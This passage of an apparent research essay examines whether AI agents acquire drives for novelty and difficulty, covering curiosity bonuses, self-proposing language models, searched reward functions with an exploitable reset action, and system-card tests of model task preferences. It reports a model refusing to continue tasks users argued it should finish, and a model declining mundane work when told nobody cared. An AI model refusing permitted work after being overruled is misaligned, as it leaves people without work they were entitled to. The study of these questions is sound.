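*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted how many new courses each version created and eventually solved, leaving out any that were too easy or too hard for all the agents so far. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because it described courses with a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, which allow only so many courses. The new version drew the ground with small, growing neural networks, which allowed far more shapes. Its count slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds as the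 courses took longer to solve, but it was still rising almost steadily when the experiment ended at 60,000. The researchers expect even this world to run out of new courses that the walker can physically cross.

They also replaced their hand-made measure of novelty with a more general one, which counted a course as new if it changed the ranking of the agents. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A thousand slightly different flat courses would produce much the same ranking and so add little novelty.

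In broader worlds, even a good measure of novelty and difficulty can let through endless tasks that nobody cares about. A household robot, for example, could practise putting a cup down in ever more exact positions. One remedy, used in the 2023 system OMNI, is to have a language model judge which tasks are interesting. Hughes and colleagues see promise in this approach because language models have learned human ideas of what is interesting from their training data. The judgement therefore comes indirectly from people rather than from the agent's own training.

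### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both proposes problems about short programs and solves them. The model must predict a program's output from its code and input, find a possible input from its code and output, or work out the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to discard invalid problems and check the answers, and the solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

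The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If every attempt or no attempt succeeds, the proposer earns 0. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the success rate. If the solver has probability p of success on each of n attempts, the average reward for the problem is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The second term removes the reward for cases in which every attempt failed. With eight attempts, an illustrative number, this gives:

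| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.13 |

The reward peaks at about 26 percent. A proposer trained this way would pass the earlier puzzle test for a drive for challenge, but the designers built the preference for challenge into the objective. They also control which level of difficulty earns the most reward. For example, with 64 attempts per problem, the peak would move to about 6 percent.

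This rule keeps the difficulty rising as long as the solver improves. When the solver's success on a type of problem goes from 26 to 60 percent, the proposer's reward for it drops from 0.65 to 0.40, so harder problems become relatively more rewarding. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the same effect in a system that writes questions for a model to answer with a search engine.

Zhao and colleagues describe their model as proposing tasks that maximise its own learning progress, but the reward measures how difficult the tasks currently are for the solver. For example, a program might scramble a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even. The solver would be right half the time and learn nothing, yet the proposer would earn about 0.5 for each such problem unless a filter removed it. Rewarding a fall in the solver's errors would avoid this, because its guesses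 would not improve with practice.

Training raised average scores in coding and mathematics by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, respectively. These gains show that the self-made problems were useful, but they don't measure how long a model can keep finding new ones. "Zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no outside problems or answers. The model had already learned from a large body of human text and code, and the researchers prompted it to make each problem different from examples of its earlier ones.

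Other systems have followed a similar plan, including R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Writing and many other activities have no equivalent of the Python interpreter, so systems that set their own tasks in these areas need another source of feedback. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) combines a challenger and a solver with a judge. A model used as a judge can be wrong, and a proposer trained on its judgments may find problems that exploit its mistakes.

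### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model tries?

Self-set problems can teach a model new methods only if it sometimes tries something unusual. There is evidence that reinforcement learning makes this less likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after this training on problems whose answers a program can check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

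A hypothetical example shows why k matters. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model scores almost three times as high as the untrained model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the untrained model solves twice as many problems when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues report this kind of trade-off and conclude that all the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the untrained models. On their account, training made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and the model lost some solutions it had found only occasionally.

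The update rule makes this result plausible. If training samples eight answers to problem B, there is an 85 percent chance that none is right, so there is usually no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on problem A keeps strengthening whatever works for A. Because the model uses the same weights for both problems, this may displace the rare approach that worked for B.

I am less sure that the reasoning was "already present". A language model that samples its words at random gives almost every text some small probability, so in a weak sense almost every solution is present before training starts. At large k, pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes, particularly when the answer is a single number. If training makes a model reliably produce a solution that used to appear once in a thousand attempts, the model's ability has improved, even if it hasn't discovered anything.

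*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training often has this narrowing effect but argues that a different method can avoid it. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. So reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's range, but here the new reasoning came from a teacher. Jiang and colleagues' method, described earlier, also limited the narrowing, without a teacher.

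Absolute Zero has a related limit. Its proposer gets no reward for problems that the solver never solves, so the reward favours problems that the current model can already sometimes solve. The limit can move as the model improves, but only through a series of problems that the model can sometimes solve at each stage.

### Where the novelty comes from

The best evidence that optimisation pressure alone can produce open-ended exploration comes from competition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, as open-ended for human observers, because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that people could learn from. It did this although it was rewarded only for winning. But as with hide-and-seek, people had invented the game, and its rules limited what the system could discover.

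Biological evolution has produced new forms for billions of years without a designer, but this doesn't settle whether trained agents need one, because in evolution the environment grows along with the organisms. In an example from *Enhanced POET*, giraffes are one solution to the problem posed by tall trees, and evolution produced both. It is also uncertain how much of this variety comes from selection pressure. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists who think that complexity grows mainly as a by-product of random change, and that strong selection can hold it back by eliminating every departure from what already works. The biologists' view is controversial, but it fits the result in the deceptive maze.

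I conclude that optimisation pressure is not enough for lasting open-endedness. It trains agents to turn opportunities into skills, often in ways nobody foresaw, but something else has to keep supplying the opportunities. In hide-and-seek, the opponents supplied them until they had used up what the boxes, ramps and physics allowed. POET needed random changes to its courses, a filter for difficulty and selection for novelty. The self-taught language models needed a reward for difficulty, a way to check answers and pretraining on human writing. A richer world can delay a plateau in progress, as POET's successor showed, but it is still unknown whether any artificial world can delay it indefinitely.

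Even a system that never levelled off might contain no agent with a drive for novelty. New strategies in hide-and-seek took millions of games to appear, so an agent could not choose between an old strategy and the next new one within any one game. POET's walkers did not choose their obstacle courses. The proposer in Absolute Zero comes closest to such a choice, because it sees some of its earlier problems and decides what to pose next. But it was instructed to make new problems different from those and rewarded for difficulty, so if it kept seeking new and hard problems after training, that preference would come at least partly from its designers.

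## What happens when curiosity is put into the reward?

Designers who want an agent to seek novelty can reward it for doing so. The training objective then becomes the sum

r_t = e_t + i_t,

where e_t is the task reward at step t and i_t is the novelty bonus. They usually add the bonus because the task reward comes too rarely to teach the agent anything. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and an agent that acts at random may never reach one. Since the objective itself rewards novelty, these experiments show how a drive for novelty affects behaviour but not whether one can arise unasked. Experiments in which a computer search sets the bonus come closer to that question.

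### Measuring what is new

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of visits. If the agent has been in a situation n times, the bonus can be 1/√n, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that counts are hard to use in large worlds, where an agent visits most situations at most once.

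Designers can instead reward prediction error. A network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is the size of its mistake. As the network learns about familiar places, its errors there shrink, and the agent has to go elsewhere to earn the bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the formula

i_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

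where φ(s_{t+1}) is a compact description of the next image, φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the network's prediction of that description, and η here sets the size of the bonus. To learn the descriptions, they trained another network to work out which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. That network has to register a wall coming closer when the agent steps forward, but it has no use for leaves moving in the wind. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent got through a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

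### The noisy television

A well-known flaw in rewarding prediction error is that an agent can maximize its reward by watching a television that shows random static. The next picture is unpredictable, so the error never shrinks. Moving leaves would have the same effect on an agent that predicted every pixel, which is why Pathak and colleagues filtered them out.

Their filter removes only what the agent can't influence, so a remote control could defeat it. Pressing a button changes the picture, so the descriptions have to include the picture, but the agent still can't predict the next one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda, Pathak and others gave curiosity agents a television whose channel they could change. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to collect the task reward.

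In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes rewarding improvement in place of error. The agent stores everything it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its bonus is the number of bits it saves:

i = L_before(h) − L_after(h),

where h is the stored history and L is the number of bits needed to encode it before and after the latest learning. Newton's law of gravity is a large saving of this kind, because one short rule replaces long records of falling apples.

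Suppose an agent watches 100 frames on each of three channels, learns what it can, and then watches 100 more. Each frame is black or white, and prediction error is measured in bits of surprisal.

| Channel | Prediction error on the second 100 frames | Bits needed to store the first 100, before and after learning | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always black, long familiar | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| A pattern that repeats every 8 frames | 0 | 100, then about 8 | about 92 |
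| Random static | 100 | 100, then 100 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error settles on the static, while an agent rewarded for the bits it saves by improving its compression chooses the repeating pattern and leaves it once there is nothing more to learn. The second reward is learning progress, as in the studies of children and adults, but calculated over the agent's whole history.

Progress is expensive to measure, because the system has to compare its predictions before and after each piece of learning. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it, and Burda and colleagues looked for a cheaper remedy. They took a network f with random weights, froze it, and trained a second network f̂ to reproduce its output for every image x that the agent saw. The bonus is

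i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is small for images like those the second network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. The same image always produces the same target, so there is nothing random to predict. (Static still shows a new picture every moment, so the protection depends on the second network generalising from one screen of static to the next.)

Another option is to reward the amount of learning, for instance how far a predictor's weights move. This can also fail on noise. A predictor that estimates the average of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, will settle near 0.5, but it will still be off by about 0.5 on each toss. If it corrects a tenth of its error every time, its estimate keeps moving by about 0.05 per toss and keeps earning reward. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 bonuses in a simple test with many predictors. Rewards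 for the amount of learning worked well if each predictor slowed its own learning when it could make no more progress. In the coin example, the estimate would then move less and less, and the reward would shrink accordingly.

### What curious agents do

Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus as their only reward. The agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and 21 in one run. They picked up objects and opened doors because doing so led to new rooms, but they had no incentive to continue once such interactions became repetitive. With the game's own reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

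How much a curious agent explores also depends on how its reward handles death. If the expected novelty bonus drops to zero at "game over", the agent has less reason to risk a jump towards a secret room. Agents explored more rooms when the calculation of future novelty continued past the end of a game, because dying then only meant replaying familiar rooms that earned little bonus.

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent whose behaviour looks more like an infant's. The agent moved around a simulated ten-by-ten-metre room and could push or turn nearby objects. One network, the world-model, learned to work out which action had produced a sequence of images. Another, the self-model, learned to predict how wrong the world-model would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with large predicted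 errors.

At first, Haber and colleagues' agent mostly moved itself around, and its world-model's errors fell as it learned the effects of its own motion. The errors rose again when the agent turned to objects, which are much harder to predict. Eventually it had an object within reach in about 60 percent of frames. When the room held two objects, agents that looked 40 steps ahead later gathered both and played with them together, while agents that looked only 5 steps ahead never reached that stage. The researchers did not program these stages, but they wrote the rule that made the agent prefer situations its world-model predicted badly.

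Behaviour learned from a curiosity reward may not last. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated robot arm and a small simulated humanoid for actions whose outcomes were predicted poorly. The arm learned to lift cubes and balance them on their edges, and the humanoid learned to stand on one foot and to catch itself after leaping backwards. As the arm kept lifting the red cube, the outcome became predictable and the reward shrank. The arm then learned to do something else, such as moving the cube out of the workspace, and the new behaviour replaced the lifting. Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training and gave five of them, picked at random, to an agent that had to learn to lift the red cube. It learned about as fast as an agent trained with a hand-designed series of rewards, and copies from the middle of the curiosity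 training helped most.

Curiosity can also speed up learning without changing final performance much. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to obey commands such as "push red cube". The robots practised 60 of 180 possible commands and were then tested on the other 120. They succeeded 85.1 percent of the time with a bonus for informative experience and 41 percent without it. But robots without the bonus reached 80.8 percent after twice as much training.

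### Bonuses for language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty and curiosity among five strategies for helping language models explore as they learn to reason. The difficulty resembles that of Montezuma's Revenge, since only the final answer earns a reward and the model must first find a long chain of correct steps by chance. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), training on accuracy alone also makes models explore less over time, until their performance levels off or falls. The paper adds a term for entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

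The exploration bonuses used in video games are hard to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that counts are useless because there are so many possible texts, and that prediction error and random network distillation require additional networks, which are cumbersome at this scale. It instead computes a bonus for diverse answers from the model's own internal representations.

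*CDE* (2025) has a simpler solution, which is to reward answers that the model itself finds improbable. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t),

where π(o_t) is the probability the model gave to token t in its context. If that probability is typically 0.9, B is 0.11, and if it is typically 0.5, B is 0.69. The method scales B and then caps it at a fixed fraction of the task reward. Where a wrong answer earns 0, the cap is 0 too, so the model gains only from unusual answers that are right.

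Such a bonus rewards the model for departing from its habits while it works on a problem someone else chose. The model can't choose a subject because it is less familiar than others, so any preference that remains after this training would more likely be about how to solve problems than about what to find out.

### When the bonus stops

Researchers could test whether an agent has acquired its own drive for novelty by removing the curiosity bonus, continuing to train the agent on the task reward alone, and checking whether it still seeks novelty. Freezing the weights would make the test too easy to pass, because the bonus affects the agent only through weight updates, so a frozen agent would keep doing whatever it last learned to do.

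The single-weight agent from the coin example, without the coin, shows what to expect. Suppose that choosing the new option always costs it c in task reward and earns a bonus b. The average gradient on its novelty weight is (b − c) × p(1 − p) while the bonus lasts and −c × p(1 − p) afterwards. The weight goes back the way it came at a different speed, so n updates with the bonus take n(b − c)/c updates without it to undo. With a bonus of 0.25 and 10,000 updates:

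| Cost of choosing the new option | Average updates needed to undo the preference |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 240,000 |
| 0 | never |

In this toy model, a preference for novelty lasts long after its bonus ends if it reduces the agent's reward only slightly. A real network would probably lose the preference sooner, because training on anything else changes the same weights, as happened with the robot arm's early skills.

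Another problem with the real agents is that the part that detects novelty lies outside the policy. In Burda and colleagues' design, the pair of networks that computes the bonus is used only to produce reward. Once the designers switch the bonus off, the policy gets no signal of what is new unless it has a memory and has learned to detect novelty itself. Haber and colleagues' agent differs because it uses its self-model to choose every action. It would keep seeking errors with all its weights frozen, but only because its designers built that rule into how it chooses actions.

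Pathak and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. An agent trained by curiosity on the first level of Mario explored later levels faster than one starting from scratch, and another that had learned to walk along corridors in Doom did the same on a new map with different textures. Agents can therefore use exploration skills in places other than where they learned them. But an agent that only knows how to walk down corridors without hitting the walls would do as well on the new map as one that wants to see unfamiliar rooms. Groth and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the curiosity bonus stayed on throughout and only the reward for particular behaviours faded.

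A more direct test would use agents with a memory and train half of them with a novelty bonus. The researchers would then remove the bonus, train all the agents on the task for thousands more updates, and offer them a detour to a new room that never holds any reward. If the agents that had received the bonus still took the detour more often than the others, their drive for novelty would have outlasted the bonus.

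### Letting a search choose the reward

So far, designers have set the value of novelty by hand. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward itself as something to search for, much as evolution "chose" what animals find satisfying. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. The designers fix a measure of fitness F, such as the number of meals eaten, and a range of environments.
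2. A search proposes a reward function r.
3. A new agent spends one lifetime in an environment drawn at random, learning from r alone.
4. The designers score that lifetime by F and average over many agents.
5. The search keeps the reward function with the highest average.

In symbols, the best reward is r* = arg max_r E[F(h)], where h is the history of a lifetime. Steps 2 and 5 form the outer loop, and the learning in step 3 is the inner loop. The candidates include a reward for fitness alone, so the best reward can't do worse than that one. It may do better, in which case it rewards something other than fitness.

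Their first experiment took place on a grid of six squares by six with two boxes in the corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the very next step. The boxes stayed put for a lifetime but lay in different corners for different agents. In one version there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and these did best:

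| The agent's situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened one box, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, has just opened one box, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
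| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Fitness counted only meals, but both rewards encouraged opening boxes. In the second version, opening a box was the least unpleasant thing a hungry agent could do. The agent therefore ran back and forth opening empty boxes for half its life, and by the time food appeared it knew how to get to the boxes and open them. An observer who saw only the first half would have thought it was playing with boxes for the sake of it.

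The second experiment produced a reward for novelty. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and after the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square, and it planned as if its current observation told it everything, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some. The search could combine two rewards, 1 for eating and

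1 − 1/c

for taking an action that the agent had last taken in that place c steps ago. The best combination had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing what it had not done recently. At those weights, repeating an action after ten steps earned about 0.89, six times as much as a worm.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
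| Best combination | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate hardly any, because it got stuck waiting where it wrongly predicted one. Singh and colleagues included the second reward, for novelty, among the options because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search determined only how much weight to give it.

Both winning rewards make up for something the agent lacks. The agent in the first experiment would have learned to feed itself from a reward for meals alone if it had lived long enough in an unchanging world. The agent in the second had no way to use what it knew about where worms could not be. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of a limited agent, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, apply the idea to agents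 with limited computing resources. Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity in for the same reason, arguing that an ideal learner would discover for itself how useful curiosity is, but a real one has too little time.

### Learned rewards

The outer loop can also use gradient descent. According to Metoyer, Zheng and colleagues did this in 2018 by adjusting the parameters of a bonus in whatever direction raised the task reward. In outline, let θ stand for the policy's weights and ν for the parameters of the bonus. The inner step trains the policy on task reward plus bonus, giving new weights θ′ that depend on ν. The outer step then changes the bonus:

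ν ← ν + β ∇_ν J(θ′),

where J is the expected task reward alone and β is a step size. A part of the bonus grows if training on it made the policy better at the task.

In a further study in 2020, Zheng and colleagues learned rewards over many agent lifetimes. They reported that these rewards also helped other kinds of agents and worked when the environment's dynamics changed. The same year, Alet and colleagues searched over short programs that compute a curiosity bonus and found two that matched or beat published, human-designed methods in very different domains. If these reports hold up, part of what makes curiosity useful is general enough for an automatic search to find.

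### A searched reward meets a shortcut

Metoyer tested how far such a reward can be trusted. His agents lived in small grid worlds and had four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need h runs from 0 to 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows at its own rate, possibly zero, and falls when the matching event happens. The bonus is the drop in the weighted total,

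i_t = V(h_t) − V(h_{t+1}), with V(h) = Σ w_k h_k².

A search method called CMA-ES, which repeatedly shifts the region it samples from, tried 120 settings of the weights and rates. A second search drew 120 settings at random. Including re-evaluation of the finalists, the two searches took 1,560 training runs on two tasks. Metoyer published his planned tests before he had any results.

The reward function that CMA-ES produced rewards only the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode, because the needs behind those actions do not return once met. The need for new views is the only one that returns. The first pickup earns a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. The function looks more like White's "effectance", the motive to have an effect on one's surroundings, than like a taste for novelty alone.

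He then trained agents on a task the search had never used, in which they had to find a key in a side room and open a locked door. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, and each method had 20 runs with different random seeds.

| Reward added to the task reward | Average success | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views in each episode | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
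| Best from random draws | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched reward clearly transferred, but the hand-designed one did much better. The hand-designed reward also rewarded exploring, while its other two needs counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door. Metoyer suggests that the searched drive to open things was used up on the first door the agent reached, though he did not test this. The searched reward scored higher (0.349 against 0.073) on one of the two original tasks, where the hand-designed reward could use only general events. The CMA-ES reward did not differ reliably from the best random draw on either original task, so useful drives were apparently easy to find among the four events Metoyer had picked.

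Finally, he gave the agents a free action that set every need to zero. Using it at the start of an episode gives a bonus of 0.64, the maximum for a whole episode, and leaves no further bonus for a first pickup or a first door. Agents with the searched reward had learned one task in all 20 runs. When the free action was added, average success on that task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs solved it. Agents with no bonus had reached 0.286 on the same task, with different seeds.

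Turner's argument that agents won't come to seek reward itself depends partly on their never trying the button. Here the button was one of seven actions, so an agent moving at random would press it about every seventh step, and training could strengthen pressing from the beginning. Yet late in training the agents pressed it on only 7.9 percent of steps, less often than chance, and still behaved almost at random. The button seems to have hurt them mainly because the bonus no longer guided them towards keys and doors. The search had no way to guard against this, since none of its training worlds contained such a button.

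### Do large models train in two loops?

Singh and colleagues' experiments show that selection can build a drive for novelty into an agent if two conditions hold. An outer loop must select the reward that an inner loop learns from, and the inner learner must be too limited to succeed by pursuing the goal directly.

Pretraining a language model doesn't fit this description, because gradient descent reduces the prediction error directly and nothing selects a reward for the network to learn from later. Reinforcement learning after pretraining fits if researchers count as the outer loop. They try different rewards on a learner with a limited computing budget and keep those that raise test scores, including bonuses like the one in *CDE*. A drive that developed this way would still have come from the training objective.

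For drives nobody asked for, the most relevant interpretation treats gradient descent as the outer loop and the model's learning within a task as the inner loop, as in meta-reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues' outer loop, like the genome, could pass on very little, in this case a few reward values. Gradient descent isn't limited in this way, so it can instil a whole strategy, including the rule to stop exploring when information no longer helps. This makes a crude, permanent reward for novelty less necessary.

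The inner learner may still be so limited that a crude rule works best. The worm-eating agent did best with a strong preference for whatever it had not done lately, because it couldn't keep track of where it had looked. A language model that loses track of a long task might likewise earn more reward by trying something it hasn't tried recently than by relying on its own poor estimates of what each piece of information is worth. A model that had absorbed this rule might keep following it when there was nothing left to gain. Training would favour the rule only if the tasks were long and varied and often rewarded a fresh attempt. Long tasks with tools and repeated attempts fit these conditions better than short problems that end with a single answer.

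## Do language models prefer difficult and novel tasks?

Users usually decide what language models work on, but researchers can learn which tasks a model favours by offering it two and telling it to carry out the one it picks. These choices are evidence of a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which the model only reports. Tests of both kinds of preference in 2026 suggest that many models favour demanding or inventive tasks over trivial ones, but it is much less clear whether difficulty or novelty attracts them.

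### Choosing between two tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on how the company tested this language model, describes a test with 3,600 tasks. A language model wrote the tasks, and 3,170 of them resembled what people really ask Claude to do. The rest covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a subject of its own choosing. In each trial, the model chose between two tasks, and the prompt told it that the choice was entirely up to it. After 50 rounds, each task had an Elo rating, a score that rises each time the task is chosen and rises more when the rejected task has a high rating.

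A language model also scored each task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, which ran from 0 for a one-word answer to 10 for a research-level problem. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. The link with difficulty seemed stronger in more capable models and was strongest in Mythos Preview. It was also the only model tested to significantly favour tasks with more agency, meaning more freedom to decide what to do.

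In this set of tasks, difficulty correlated at 0.76 with novelty and at 0.83 with complexity, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which of the three the model responded to. Anthropic investigated one odd result, the model's liking for tasks about inventing languages. Mythos Preview liked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems just as much. When the researchers reduced the language task to writing a simple vocabulary list, it lost much of its appeal. They concluded that the preference follows complexity and novelty rather than the subject. But a vocabulary list is also easier to write than a whole language and leaves less room for invention, so this comparison doesn't separate novelty from difficulty either.

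The preferences were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the question. Rankings from most versions correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, including versions that asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The exception was a version that asked which task was most helpful, whose rankings correlated at only 0.48 with the model's preferences. In one case, Mythos Preview chose designing an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a low-cost water filter, although it wrote in its reasoning that the filter was more useful.

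This is the closest these tests come to making an agent give something up for novelty, because Anthropic trains its models to be helpful. It still falls some way short. The model ranked helpfulness itself, and its ranking may differ from what training rewarded. It also had no reason to think that its choice would leave anyone without clean water.

### Varying one thing at a time

Correlations across thousands of unrelated tasks can mislead. If harmful requests tended to be easy, a model that avoided harm would appear to prefer difficult tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, used a better method. The researchers wrote families of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty, and were otherwise as similar as possible. They measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of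 reference tasks. If it chose the easy version 40 percent of the time and a version one step harder 46 percent of the time, the slope for difficulty would be 6 percentage points per step.

Preference rose more steeply with task difficulty in Mythos 5 than in any other model tested, though only slightly more than in Mythos Preview. In every model, preference rose with difficulty only up to a point and then fell. In both Mythos models, preference kept rising, without reaching a limit, with generativity, the degree to which a task calls for invention instead of retrieving information.

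Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, reported results from the same test. Sonnet 5 also preferred moderately difficult tasks, but it did not show the same unlimited preference for invention.

| Model | As difficulty rises | As the need for invention rises | What it favoured most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Preference rises, then falls | Preference keeps rising | Ethical and personal dilemmas, AI introspection, worldbuilding |
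| Mythos 5 | Preference rises, then falls | Preference keeps rising | Creative stories and worldbuilding, urgent technical problems, AI introspection |
| Sonnet 5 | Preference rises, then falls | Preference rises, then falls | Beneficial and high-stakes tasks |

Not all Claude models share this taste for creative work. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released before Mythos 5, most preferred urgent debugging and rigorous mathematics, which are difficult but not especially novel tasks.

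A peak in preference at moderate difficulty meets one part of the earlier puzzle test for a drive for challenge. These experiments can't show the other part, a move to harder puzzles as the agent improves, because the model made each choice separately. A wish to be useful could also produce the peak, because a model helps little by answering a question anyone could look up and not at all by failing at a problem beyond its ability. The task families were meant to hold usefulness fixed, but it is hard to make a request more difficult without also making help with it more valuable.

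Choosing a hard task is also different from persisting with one. According to Anthropic, several internal users of Mythos Preview reported that it sometimes gave up on a task as too difficult and refused to continue even after they argued with it. Harlow's monkeys, by contrast, kept working on their puzzle without reward or urging.

### Do models choose what they say they like?

Eleos AI Research, an independent organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, examined two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a summary of its findings, which draw on 259 interviews and on automated tests. The model's stated preferences between tasks were largely consistent, but they only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

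This is hard to reconcile with the company's own results, in which Mythos Preview chose difficult and inventive tasks. Eleos tested earlier versions of the model, so the preference may have appeared or strengthened late in training. It may also depend on which tasks the model is offered. Until someone repeats both tests on the same version of the model, using the same tasks, the system-card results are weaker evidence of a stable preference than they seem.

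Eleos also found a way to expose preferences that habitual obedience can hide. Mythos Preview wrote cheerful corporate prose when instructed to. When the prompt said that the user did not care whether the work got done, it often declined these tasks, but not other mundane ones. The same method could test for a drive for challenge by offering the model an easy problem and a hard one and saying that nobody needs either answer.

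*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between models' reports and their choices. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for a range of tasks from 0 to 100. The kind of task accounted for 68 percent of the variation in scores, with coding near the top and repetitive work, such as counting to a billion, near the bottom. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

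These results are compatible with those of Eleos. Even a crude report will predict many choices when the tasks include counting to a billion. Eleos compared reports and choices only among harmless tasks, where the differences may have been smaller.

Nahum and colleagues also had the models rate each task for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Ratings for challenge correlated with those for interest and value, and the three formed what the researchers call a "want" factor, which was the stronger predictor of overall motivation. So the models described challenging tasks as ones they wanted to do. People often talk about challenge this way, so a model could produce the pattern by learning how the words go together.

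Short additions to the prompt changed both the models' ratings and their choices. The models were more likely to choose a task when offered a $1,000 reward for it. They strongly avoided a task when the prompt said that it was probably too difficult for them and that there was no point in trying hard. Because this addition discouraged effort as well as describing the task as difficult, it might put off even an agent that enjoyed a challenge. Still, the results show that what a model is told about a task can affect its choice more than the task itself does.

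### Avoiding tedium

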